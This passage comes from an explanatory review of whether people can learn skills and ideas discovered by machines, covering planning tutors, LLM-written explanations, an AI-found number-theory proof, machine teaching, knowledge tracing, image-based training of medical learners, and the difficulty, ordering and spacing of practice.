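| Flight-planning game a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 | 0.69 |
| Different web, equal rewards at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 | 0.61 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 | 0.18 |

For the web with equal rewards, a second tutor trained people to use a more complicated strategy. Their scores improved, but they used a strategy similar to the best one in only 16.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent after practice alone.

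The road trip tested whether people would use the original strategy in a task that looked very different. They had to find cheap hotels along a route that ended in a city with an airport. Hotel prices varied most in cities with airports, so it was best to check those first. Almost everyone in the tutor's group had learned to start at the end in the spider game, but they did so on only 46 percent of road trips, compared with 39 percent after practice alone. Their advantage over the group with feedback on moves was not statistically significant. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in daily life, because doing both tasks in one online session made it easier to see that they were related.

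Falk Lieder, one of the researchers, argues in *Learning to make better decisions* that people learn how to think partly from how their thinking feels, and that careful thought often feels tedious while wishful thinking feels good. Making people wait after a poor click is meant to correct this. Neither the waiting nor the highlighting helped significantly on its own, but together they raised scores from 75.8 to 87.5.

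In this case the machine's discovery was modest. People who had only practiced still started at the end of the web in about two thirds of trials, and the strategy can be stated in one sentence. None of the six main experiments compared the tutor with telling people that sentence. Later tutors taught strategies for larger problems, as in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), and for problems with incomplete information, as in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments* (2023). But *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024), which describes a tutor for choosing between projects, notes that nobody had previously applied these methods to naturalistic problems.

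### Explanations written by language models

A language model could put a machine's strategy into words, unlike the chess puzzles or the planning tutor's waits. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* with active learning, the strategy of choosing the most informative example or test. Participants saw an electrical circuit with one faulty component and had to choose the first test to run.

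The best test divides the possible faults into two equal groups. If p is the smaller group's share of the possible faults, the test provides this much information, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four provides 1 bit, while one that separates one from seven provides only 0.54.

A program used a single circuit to learn the strategy as a set of short logical rules. Language models translated the rules into English and combined the translations into explanations. Three models, two of which had helped write the explanations, then graded them. The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations for errors before using them.

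The experiment had 144 participants after six people were excluded for taking too long. Forty learned from feedback on their own answers, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. All of them then worked on new circuits, blocked water pipes and a search for a number in an ordered list, three tasks for which the same strategy works.

The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in any of the three tasks. But among the 56 participants who did well on their first circuits problem, those who read the experts' explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher than those who read none and 0.97 higher than those who read the models'. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers also looked at subgroups based on reading speed and difficulty, so a new trial would need to confirm the result.

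The grading models' failure is more informative. They rated the new explanations above the handwritten templates that had taught people in earlier experiments, including one in which people worked out a sorting method. Ai and colleagues suspect that the new explanations were too long for such a simple task and took more effort to read than the problem took to solve. The grading instructions rewarded depth and detail without penalising this extra effort. The models that wrote the explanations date from early 2025. Newer ones may explain better, but developers would still need to test their explanations on people.

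### A technique from a machine's proof

A mathematical proof, unlike a chess engine's move, gives people steps they can check for themselves. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture that Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi had posed in 1966. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. The conjecture was that if every number in a primitive set is large, the sum of 1/(n ln n) over the set cannot be much more than 1.

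Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture after four years of work, had also worked on this one for years. According to Lichtman, everyone who had studied such problems since Erdős's first paper on them in 1935 had begun by translating them into probability. This step was so natural that they overlooked an alternative. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof instead used the von Mangoldt function, Λ. If q is a power of a prime number p, Λ(q) is ln p, and otherwise it is 0. For any positive whole number n, the values of Λ for all its divisors add up to ln n. For example, the divisors of 12 for which Λ is not 0 are 2, 3 and 4, and ln 2 + ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 12.

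Dividing these values by ln n gives weights that add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of a random walk. From 12, the walk moves to 6 (dividing by 2) with a probability of 28 percent, to 3 (dividing by 4) with 28 percent, and to 4 (dividing by 3) with 44 percent. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting the members therefore can't add up to more than 1. For large numbers, mathematicians can arrange a walk that visits n with a probability close to 1/(n ln n), which gives the limit in the conjecture.

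Lichtman, Terence Tao and several colleagues turned the idea into a general method. They used it to prove another conjecture from 1966 and a revised version of a conjecture that specialists had seen as unifying the area. The method also gave a short new proof of the result that had taken Lichtman four years. Tao said the AI's proof had revealed a closer link between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit.

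This is the clearest case of experts taking a reusable idea from a machine, since they applied it to other problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the first proofs of several of the further results, and an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped with another. The mathematicians contributed some of the main steps and produced the final proofs. They were also among the people best prepared to understand the idea, because they already knew the von Mangoldt function well and had to learn only that it was useful here.

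### What people have not taken over

People have so far learned compact pieces of knowledge from machines, including corner sequences in Go, a rule about where to look first, a set of weights for divisors and perhaps a few plans in chess. Most of the learners were already experts, and the planning game took only minutes to understand.

People have not acquired the machines' capacity for calculation. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero can defend complicated positions that a person with limited time and energy may sensibly avoid by choosing a safer move. AlphaZero also gains nothing by winning quickly. Its best move may therefore be a poor choice for someone who can't calculate what comes next, and teaching people such moves could make them play worse. In Go, Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates in balanced positions rise steadily through the late middlegame, while engines'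 error rates seem to stay low. Professionals appear to have learned to enter more complex positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs do.

People also have trouble judging when a new idea applies. In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues found that people kept using a strategy they had learned even in a game where it had no particular advantage. Schut and colleagues suggest that much of AlphaZero's strength comes from its flexibility about which concepts matter in a position, whereas people rely on general principles such as getting the king to safety early. A few puzzles can illustrate one concept but are unlikely to teach people how to weigh it against the others.

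Schut and colleagues also searched only for concepts that a single direction in the network could represent, and kept only those that another network could learn from examples. Some of AlphaZero's skill may depend on many small judgements that work only in combination. If most of a superintelligence's ability depended on such combinations, it could explain a particular discovery to people without enabling them to make the next one.

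## Choosing examples with a model of the learner

The researchers who studied AlphaZero tested whether a chess concept was teachable by first teaching it to a weaker program. The program stood in for a human pupil, though nobody had shown that the two learn from the same examples. Researchers in a field called machine teaching also start with a stand-in. They write down a model of the learner and compute which examples will teach it best.

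### Two examples instead of a thousand

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a task in which a learner has to find a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1. Each example is a number labelled "positive" if it is at or above the cut-off and "negative" if it is below.

With random examples, the learner knows only that the cut-off lies between the highest negative number and the lowest positive one. This gap is about 1/n wide after n examples, so finding the cut-off to within 0.001 takes about a thousand examples. A learner who can ask for the label of any number needs about ten questions, because asking about the midpoint of the remaining range halves it, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A teacher who knows that the cut-off is 0.3 can show two examples, 0.2995 labelled negative and 0.3005 labelled positive. The teacher can reach any precision with two examples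 by moving them closer together.

In general, the teacher looks for the set of examples D that solves this problem:

minimise Error(θ) + η × Cost(D), where θ = Learn(D)

Learn(D) is what the learner believes after studying D, and Error(θ) measures how far this is from what the teacher wanted to convey. Cost(D) can be the number of examples or the effort of studying them, and η is the weight given to it. Zhu and colleagues compare the teacher to a geologist who can classify rocks but can't put that ability directly into a student's mind, so must choose which rocks to show.

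Learn(D) is the difficult part, because the right examples depend on who is learning. Suppose the lesson is that y is twice x, and the teacher shows one example with x = 1. A learner that fits its examples exactly needs to see y = 2. Some statistical programs instead shrink their estimates towards zero to avoid overfitting, estimating the multiplier as xy/(x² + λ), where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. With λ = 0.5, the true example, y = 2, gives an estimate of 1.33, so the teacher has to show y = 3 to get an estimate of 2. The exact learner would conclude from that example that the multiplier is 3.

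People also differ from the ideal learner in the threshold example. A novice could learn almost nothing from the pair of nearly identical rocks that teaches the ideal learner everything, because the novice may not see any difference between the rocks, or may not know which of several differences matters.

### Tracing what a person knows

A teacher who is unsure what a student knows can teach a little, ask a question and use the answer to improve their estimate. Knowledge tracing automates this. In the 1990s, Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed a version called Bayesian knowledge tracing, in which a student either has or hasn't mastered a skill and a program tracks the probability that they have.

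Suppose the program starts by giving a student a 40 percent chance of having mastered the addition of fractions. It assumes that a student with the skill slips up 10 percent of the time, that one without it guesses correctly 20 percent of the time, and that each exercise gives an unskilled student a 10 percent chance of acquiring the skill. The probability of a correct answer to the next question is then:

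0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

If the student answers correctly, the estimate of mastery rises to 0.36/0.48, or 75 percent, and then to about 78 percent to account for the chance that the student learned from the exercise. If the student answers incorrectly, the estimate falls to 8 percent, and the same adjustment raises it to 17 percent. The predicted probability of a correct answer to the next question is 74 percent after a correct answer and 32 percent after a wrong one.

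Later programs replace these few assumptions with a neural network trained on the histories of many students, and they use more of each history. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset for testing such programs, each exercise record includes the question, the skills it requires, the student's actual answer, the number of hints, whether the student revealed the solution first, and the time. The program has to predict whether the next answer will be right or, in a harder version, exactly what the student will write. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that researchers should judge language models on this task by the same next-answer test as older methods. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Abboud, early 2026) found that the small specialised programs still predicted students' answers better than several large language models, at a tiny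 fraction of the cost.

To teach a student, a system has to use its predictions about them to choose the next exercise. *KT4EQG* (2026) describes a system that estimates a student's mastery of 66 skills and selects the one with the greatest expected educational value. It mostly gave weaker students skills they had already partly mastered, and gave stronger students harder ones. This system picks one skill at a time. *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (Ozyurt, Almaci and colleagues, 2025) describes one that plans further ahead, using a reinforcement-learning program trained on a simulated student and rewarded for the student's total improvement.

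A simulated student improves in whatever way the tracing model assumes, so gains in simulation are weak evidence that real students would improve. *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026) reports a study of real students. Those whose tutor used Bayesian knowledge tracing to adjust its support averaged 72.3 on a later test, compared with 65.7 for a control group of 36. The groups started out about equal. A tutor that used reinforcement learning also beat the control condition, and the two adaptive methods did not differ significantly. But these tutors adapted the help students received, not the choice of problems.

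For a person learning algebra, the LessWrong commenter's "dense, personalized, knowledge-traced" data would consist of a list of skills, a large stock of exercises labelled with those skills, a detailed record of the person's answers, and a program that uses the record to choose the next exercise. Schools have most of these for algebra, and thousands of earlier pupils whose answers can train the program. Nobody has a list of the skills of a superintelligence, and there are no earlier pupils whose answers could train the program to teach them.

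Knowledge tracing also usually ignores why an answer was wrong. Someone who mistakes melanomas for harmless moles needs different pictures from someone who mistakes them for another cancer. *Visual Knowledge Tracing* (Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha, 2022) describes programs that predict which category a learner will choose for a particular image. One of them estimates how much weight the learner gives to each visual feature and updates those estimates after every picture. The programs that used a learner's history predicted the choices of new learners better than those that didn't.

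### Teaching people to recognise moths and tumours

Most experiments on teaching people with computed examples have used pictures. Talbot (2026), in *Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models*, reviews the early ones. In 2014, Adish Singla and colleagues chose up to seven pictures to teach a category to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and got marginal improvements. A year later, Edward Johns and colleagues adapted the choice to each learner's answers and improved overall accuracy across four tasks, with lessons of 9 to 15 pictures. Researchers have also optimised the order in which a beginner sees written words. In a 2020 study by Ayon Sen and colleagues, a neural network stood in for the beginner, and the optimised order improved its reading aloud.

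In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) used 20 pictures to teach crowd workers to sort retinal scans into two diseases and a healthy group. Workers who saw random pictures with the correct labels classified 51 percent of new scans correctly. Highlighting the parts of each picture that a vision network had used to classify it raised this to 63 percent. Using highlighted pictures chosen by an algorithm instead of at random raised it to 72 percent.

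In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered the pictures themselves. Changes to an image that are too slight for people to notice can change an ordinary vision network's answer. Engineers make a network robust by searching for such changes during training and teaching it to answer correctly anyway. Talbot and colleagues used a robust network in two ways.

They first used the network to estimate how hard a picture is for people. If the network gives the correct category a low score, the picture is probably difficult. To test this, they showed people photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 milliseconds each. When one correct and one incorrect response were picked at random, the picture identified correctly had the higher score 72 percent of the time. The score predicted difficulty better than all the earlier measures they tried, even in combination.

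They also used the network to make pictures easier. They used backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affected the score for the correct category, and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise that score. For the learning tasks, they also lowered the scores for the competing categories. They limited the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, to a maximum called ε. In the animal test, accuracy rose from 75 percent on the original photographs to 84 percent at ε = 20. Standard tools that adjust contrast and lighting changed the images more and didn't help.

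In the learning experiments, people saw a picture, chose a category and then found out the correct one. They did this 128 times, in eight blocks of 16. L-WISE gave the most help at the start. In the first block it used only the easiest 10 percent of pictures, altered with a limit of 8. Each later block added another 15 percent of the pictures and halved the limit, until the last two blocks, which used unaltered pictures of any difficulty. The control group saw random, unaltered pictures throughout. Both groups then took a test of 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback.

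The three tasks involved four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion and two kinds of colon growth. For the moths and skin lesions, the researchers replaced the category names with random Greek ones, so that participants couldn't use what they already knew about, for example, melanomas.

| Task | Guessing | Control group | L-WISE | Increase in margin over guessing | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
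| Moths | 25% | 47% | 60% | 58% | 20% |
| Skin lesions | 25% | 38% | 47% | 72% | 23% |
| Colon growths | 50% | 64% | 68% | 33% | 22% |

The increases of 33 to 72 percent are in the margin over guessing; accuracy itself rose by only 4 to 13 percentage points. People reached that accuracy in less time with the same number of pictures, taking about 11 minutes instead of 14 for the moths. In two of the tasks, more people dropped out of the control group than expected by chance. If the people who left were those who struggled most, the comparison understates the benefit.

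Talbot and colleagues tested each kind of help separately to find out which part of the method worked. They also shuffled the pictures from the first six blocks, so people got the same help without the progression from easy to hard.

| Training | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unaltered pictures | 47% | 38% |
| Altered pictures, with the changes fading | 58% | 45% |
| Altered pictures, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
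| Easier pictures, getting harder | 49% | 44% |
| Easier pictures, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Both kinds of help (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

Gradually fading out the alterations to the pictures was important. But showing easier pictures worked at least as well in random order as in a progression, so the benefit came from the pictures themselves. Learners given both kinds of help were not significantly more accurate than those given the better version of either alone, though they saved more time.

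Altering pictures too much can remove the benefit. In a pilot with skin lesions that used a limit of 20 instead of 8, the group with altered pictures did no better than the control group. The researchers suspect that people learned exaggerated features and couldn't find them in ordinary pictures, much as the exact learner takes y = 3 at face value. Strongly altered moles all began to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. In one animal photograph, the network added what looked like an extra antelope. The skin pictures also came mostly from people with pale skin, so a trainee could learn to recognise melanoma on pale skin but miss it on darker skin.

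### What people remembered weeks later

The original L-WISE experiments tested people straight after training. Talbot's thesis describes a later trial in which doctors in their first weeks of specialising in pathology practised recognising cancer in biopsies. The trial measured retention up to about two months after training. Of the 153 doctors who enrolled, 121 were in the main analysis.

Residents in the assisted group started with easier cases and gradually moved to harder ones, up to the 60th percentile of difficulty. They answered each case from the unaltered image, and could then switch between it and an exaggerated version to see which features mattered. The researchers limited the exaggeration to one large step, which mostly strengthened patterns already in the image instead of adding new ones. The control group practised on random cases with ordinary feedback. The prostate task had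 two possible answers and the breast task had three, so guessing would score 50 and 33 percent.

| Test | Prostate: control | Prostate: assisted | Breast: control | Breast: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 69.7% | 74.3% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| After 2–3 weeks | 66.4% | 68.9% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| After about 2 months | 61.8% | 66.5% | 56.9% | 58.7% |

On the prostate task, the assisted group was significantly better straight after training, but not two or three weeks later. On the breast task, it was significantly better only at the later test. Talbot suggests that the breast task was so difficult that the help made it manageable without making it too easy, but this explanation came after the results were known.

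The assisted group's apparent advantage at two months on the prostate task is weak evidence of a lasting benefit, because that group had a second round of training after the two-week test and the control group did not. With twice the training, the assisted residents might have remembered more even if the pictures had been chosen at random. The difference was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers estimated the missing results of people who had dropped out. So the trial gives some evidence that the benefit can last two weeks, but hardly any that it lasts two months. However, training for each task took only about 10 minutes, which few people would expect to produce permanent expertise.

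A separate experiment with 446 people outside medicine helps explain the modest results. Choosing easier cases improved accuracy mainly on easy test cases, while exaggerated feedback helped mainly on hard ones. People who got both, as the residents had, lost the advantage on hard cases, probably because they had practised mostly on pictures whose features were already obvious.

### When the model learns differently from the person

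L-WISE worked because the network responded to roughly the same features as people. When Talbot and colleagues used an ordinary network of the same design to alter animal pictures, people recognised them no better than the originals. The changes raised the ordinary network's own score but were not meaningful to people. A network can be a good guide to human vision without being especially good at classification. Early in robust training, when a network still made many more mistakes than it would later, its scores already predicted well which pictures people would find difficult.

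Mac Aodha and colleagues had run into the same problem with handwritten Chinese characters. Their method assumed that pictures a vision network rated as similar would also look similar to people. People who studied the computed examples got only 46 percent of new characters right, compared with 59 percent for people who studied random examples with the same kind of highlights. The fourth computed example belonged to the same category as the third but looked very different, and most learners got it wrong.

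The researchers then asked 51 people to group the characters by appearance and used these groups to build a new measure of similarity. They also rated by hand how clear each highlight was. With both changes, accuracy rose to 65 percent. The new similarity measure may have contributed little by itself, because it improved an older method without highlights only from 52 to 53 percent.

Talbot's latest approach models learning as well as vision. A simulated learner looks at a skin lesion through a robust network, which turns it into a list of 2,048 numbers, x. It has a list of weights w for each category and chooses the category with the highest w · x. After feedback, it changes the weights for the category it chose:

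change in w = η × r × σ(−r w · x) × x

Here η is the learning rate, and r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and its use here gives surprising feedback more effect. If w · x is 2, the value of σ is 0.12 for a correct answer and 0.88 for a wrong one.

A computer can teach this learner, test it, erase it and start again. Talbot began with 500 random sequences of 96 pictures and taught each to 50 simulated learners. To make each new generation, the program combined parts of two sequences, choosing those that taught best more often, and occasionally swapped or replaced a picture. After 100 generations, the best sequences raised the simulated learners' accuracy on new pictures from 50.3 to 64.0 percent.

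Talbot then tested one of the winning sequences in an experiment with 70 people. Those who studied it scored 43.9 percent and finished training in 6.6 minutes, while those who studied random sequences scored 36.8 percent and took 8.2 minutes. People gained about half as much as the simulated learners did.

The winning sequences contained unusually easy pictures, although the program had no rule favoring them. This leaves open how much the simulation contributed. In the L-WISE experiment, easier pictures in random order had already raised accuracy on skin lesions from 38 to 45 percent, without any simulation of learning. A comparison group that studied easy pictures in random order would have shown whether the evolved sequence was better than simply choosing easy pictures.

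### From recognising pictures to reasoning

Vision is a favourable case for these methods. Neuroscientists have spent years comparing vision networks with human and monkey brains, each picture has a known answer, and a learner can see more than a hundred pictures in a quarter of an hour. The tests used new pictures from the categories people had practised. None of the experiments tested whether learning to recognise moths would help someone learn to recognise beetles faster, or reason better in general.

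Learning to reason may also depend on a different process. Some psychologists think people have two systems for learning categories, one that gradually combines many features and another that tests rules they could put into words. Talbot's simulated learner resembles the gradual system. Talbot also built a rule-testing learner for the colon task. An AI model wrote its 50 candidate rules, such as whether a pattern is repetitive and grid-like. The learner uses one rule at a time and drops it after too many mistakes. Across 1,000 random sequences, how well a sequence taught the rule-tester was almost uncorrelated with how well it taught the gradual learner (0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). A sequence computed for the wrong kind of learner might therefore be no better than a random one. The rule-tester's resemblance to people is also untested.

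Nobody has a model of the learner for reasoning that is as good as robust networks are for vision. When Ai and colleagues used language models to judge explanations of a logical strategy, the explanations the models judged better did not help people. Knowledge tracing can estimate whether a student will solve an equation, but a program that chooses examples to change how the student thinks would need to predict what the student will infer from each one.

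Searching for good lessons is another obstacle. There are about 3 × 10⁹³ ways to choose and order 50 pictures from a set of 100, so no teacher could try more than a tiny fraction of them on people. Talbot trained over 900 million simulated learners in about five days on a desktop computer, which was possible only because each was so simple. A simulation detailed enough to predict how a particular person would learn to reason would presumably take far more computation, and the search would have to run it many times. This may explain the caveat in the LessWrong thread that the training might require a low-level model of the particular brain, the help of a superintelligence, or both.

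## Difficulty, order and spacing of practice

A teacher can improve practice without simulating the learner in such detail. Every teacher has to decide how hard the exercises should be, whether to mix different kinds of task, and when to return to something already learned. Engineers make the same decisions about training data, and have worked out the best choice mathematically for some of them.

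### How hard the exercises should be

Language models often learn to reason by making a group of attempts at each problem. A program marks each attempt as right (1) or wrong (0), and training compares each mark with the group's average. It then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If 8 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt is marked 0.5 above the average and each wrong one 0.5 below. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

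When a model attempts a very easy or very hard problem several times, all the attempts often get the same mark. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all n attempts get the same mark is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. With 16 attempts, that is 19 percent for a problem the model solves 90 percent of the time, and 85 percent for one it solves 99 percent of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a training method that uses this probability to decide which problems should count for less.

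If the model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, the average squared gap between a mark and the group's average is the variance, p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50 percent and falls to 0.09 when p is 90 percent. According to *Prompt replay* (2026), the most one update can improve the model is proportional to this variance, at least when training uses the plain gaps. By this measure, the best problems are the ones the model solves half the time.

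Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* by discarding problems that the model currently solved too often or too rarely. Across five mathematics tests, this raised the average score above that of ordinary training by 4.2 percentage points for a small model and 4.5 for a larger one. It also overtook ordinary training in less than half as many updates. Sorting the problems from easy to hard beforehand, which can't adjust to what the model learns during training, helped the small model much less. It raised the average from 26.3 percent with unsorted problems to 26.7 or 27.8 percent, depending on how the researchers estimated difficulty.

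Bae and colleagues also derive the 50 percent figure from the distance between the current model and the best one that training could reach. Their formula is accurate only when training heavily penalises changes to the model. With a weaker penalty, the distance is greatest for harder problems. At a penalty weight of 0.1, for example, the distance peaks at a success rate of about 10 percent, so 50 percent is not always optimal, even for machines.

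Unlike these models, a student who fails a problem every time can still learn from it by reading the solution. But a class can outgrow its textbook, much as a model outgrows its training problems. As a model improves, there are more problems that it always solves, so fewer remain useful, as *D²Evo* (2026) and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) both describe.

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, reached a different figure for tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a patch of dots is drifting left or right. In their model, the learner perceives the true strength of the evidence, Δ, plus random noise, and learning reduces the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/β, then:

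probability of a correct answer = F(βΔ)

Here F(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A small increase in the learner's precision, β, raises this probability at the rate Δ × f(βΔ), where f is the height of the curve. With β = 1, the two measures compare as follows:

| Strength of evidence (Δ) | Correct answers | Gain from better precision, Δ × f(Δ) | Variance of the marks, p(1 − p) |
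|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The gain is greatest at Δ = 1, where the learner is right 84.13 percent of the time, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85. As the learner improves, keeping this success rate requires harder examples. Noise with more extreme values lowers the optimal success rate to 82 or 75 percent.

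The two optima differ mainly because of guessing. In a two-choice task, a learner who is right half the time may know nothing. Their marks then vary as much as possible, but only by luck. A model that solves half its attempts at an open-ended mathematics problem is rarely guessing, so the difference between its right and wrong attempts is informative. Adjusting for guesses narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Someone who scores 84 percent on a two-choice task might know the answer 68 percent of the time and guess the rest.

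Wilson and colleagues confirmed the rule in two artificial networks and in a model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots, but they didn't test it on people. They also point out that some learners would have no ideal difficulty. Their derivation of the rule was new, but psychologists already used procedures that adjust difficulty after each answer, commonly aiming for 80 to 85 percent correct, and the educational idea of working just beyond a pupil's current ability goes back to Lev Vygotsky.

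### Testing the ideal success rate on people

van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues, in *Enforcing a high success percentage interferes with reward-based motor learning* (2026), compared two success rates in people. Visitors to a science museum, aged 7 to 58, drew 80 circles with their hand hidden behind a curtain. Their goal was to double the size of their first circles, but they weren't told the target and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. For one group, the computer adjusted its standard to make about half the attempts succeed. For the other, it aimed for 80 percent, though the actual rate was 72.

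By the end, the 50 percent group had made 52 percent of the required increase in size, and the other group had made 40 percent. The higher success rate didn't make people more motivated either, since both groups' average motivation rating was 3.8 out of 5.

This result is a good reason not to apply the 85 percent rule to every skill, but it does not refute the rule, because drawing a circle is not a two-choice task. To produce more successes, the computer also had to accept circles further from the target, which made success less informative. Most of the 50 percent group had taken part in an earlier study, so the researchers did not assign everyone at random at the same time.

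Matching difficulty to the learner has had mixed results. In *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators* (2023), people who trained on game levels matched to their ability needed an average of 5.8 attempts to pass a test, compared with 7.2 for those who trained on random levels and 8.2 for those with no training. But the matched group's attempts each took about a third longer than the random group's, so they may have saved little time. In *Optimizing challenge through performance-contingent practice in dart-throwing*, a study of 20 beginners, one group's distance from the board depended on their results, while the other group copied those distances regardless of their own results. Both groups improved and neither was more accurate than the other, although a study this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

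Success during practice can also be a poor guide to what people retain. Nikolaidis describes an experiment in which learners received feedback after every attempt, every 5 attempts or every 15. Those with the most frequent feedback improved fastest, but all three groups ended practice at about the same level. Two days later, the group with the least frequent feedback did best. A success rate chosen for how fast people improve in one session might therefore be wrong for a year-long course.

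### Whether to mix tasks

The order of examples matters in training a neural network because new training changes weights that older skills depend on. A learner that remembered everything and weighed it correctly would not be affected by order. Suppose a network's output is w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, and both weights start at 0. Task A requires an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. Task B requires an output of 0 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Training on A raises each weight to 1. Training on B then lowers w1 to 0, and the output for A falls from 2 to 1.

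In larger networks, this loss can be nearly total, and engineers call it catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix the tasks. If training alternates between A and B, the weights approach w1 = 0 and w2 = 2, which solve both.

People can do better with the opposite arrangement. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018), about 200 adults learned which trees to plant in each of two gardens. Leafy trees might grow well in the north garden and trees with many branches in the south, which people had to learn from the results of planting. Some practised 200 times in one garden and then 200 times in the other, while others switched gardens at random. Everyone then took a test with new trees, no feedback and random switches between gardens.

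The blocked group did better by 0.47 standard deviations, and did better even on trials when the garden had just changed, although they had experienced only one such change in training. People who had switched at random were more likely to apply a single compromise rule to both gardens. Networks, by contrast, came close to perfect performance with mixed training, but with blocked training they fell to chance on the first task after learning the second.

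The advantage of blocked practice depended on the rule. When the researchers defined good trees by a combination of leaves and branches that people couldn't easily put into words, the two schedules produced similar accuracy. For the simpler rules, blocking most helped people who already tended to see leafiness and branchiness as separate features. Flesch and colleagues gave a network a similar advantage by first training it to represent unlabeled trees, which reduced its forgetting but didn't eliminate it.

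Later experiments found the same advantage with other materials. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories set in two cafés and predicted what would happen next. They were not told that the order of events depended on the café. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference* (Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues, 2025), people learned a spatial task and a conceptual one. Mixing the two tasks was more harmful when their underlying structures were similar than when they were different.

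*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) offers an explanation, for both people and machines, of when to group related examples and when to mix them. A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, much as a person can work out a rule while keeping several examples in mind. Grouping helps this kind of learning because it makes related examples easier to compare. Slow learning through changes in weights benefits from mixing, which keeps new examples from overwriting old ones.

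In one experiment, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with colour determining one coordinate and species the other. After studying 9 of the 25 combinations, 47 of 58 people in the blocked group, which saw related examples together, could place the rest, compared with 36 of 60 in the mixed group. Russin and colleagues gave the same task to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with the examples in the prompt. Both models also did better when related examples came together. So the difference Flesch and colleagues found between people and networks seems to come partly from how each learned, since those networks could learn only by changing their weights.

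The theory also predicts that a learner that works out the rule quickly may remember less later, because it makes few errors and so its weights change little. Russin and colleagues reproduced this trade-off in their networks, and they cite experiments in which people who learned quickly with little to keep in mind also retained less.

This helps explain why blocked practice can work better in the laboratory while mixed practice works better in schools. In a trial that Doug Rohrer and colleagues published in 2020, 54 seventh-grade classes spent about four months on mathematics assignments that either mixed different kinds of problem or concentrated on one kind. On a surprise test a month later, students in the mixed classes scored 61 percent and those in the blocked classes 38 percent. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* mentions similar benefits for sports,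 foreign languages and recognising painters' styles. Psychologists had found this long before engineers mixed data for language models. According to Nikolaidis, a 1979 experiment on movement found that random practice slowed learning but improved performance ten days later.

In the tree test, people could see from a picture of the garden which rule to apply, whereas a mathematics student usually has to recognise the kind of problem first. A worksheet of 20 similar problems gives no practice at this, because the student knows the method before reading the question. The school test also came a month later, while the tree test followed immediately. Habibi (2025), in *The influence blocked versus interleaved training*, notes that mixed practice seems to have a greater advantage after a delay or a night's sleep. Mixed assignments also spread each kind of problem over more weeks, so some of their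 benefit may come from spacing.

A teacher can therefore use both, keeping a new rule separate until students understand it and then mixing it with others. Good textbooks already do roughly this. The evidence for always starting with easy examples is weaker. Animal trainers depend on graded steps, and pigeons learn the concepts "same" and "different" much more easily from a small set of examples that gradually grows. But in the L-WISE experiments, easier pictures helped at least as much in random order as in order of increasing difficulty.

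### When to review

Hermann Ebbinghaus described the benefit of spacing in 1885, after years of memorising nonsense syllables. *Parallels between spacing effects during behavioral and cellular learning* (Kornmeier and Sosic-Vasic, 2012) reports that spaced study can be twice as efficient as the same study packed together. Moderate intervals work best, and modern scheduling programs try to calculate the best interval for each fact and each student.

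The simplest model of forgetting is:

probability of recall = 2^(−time since last review / half-life)

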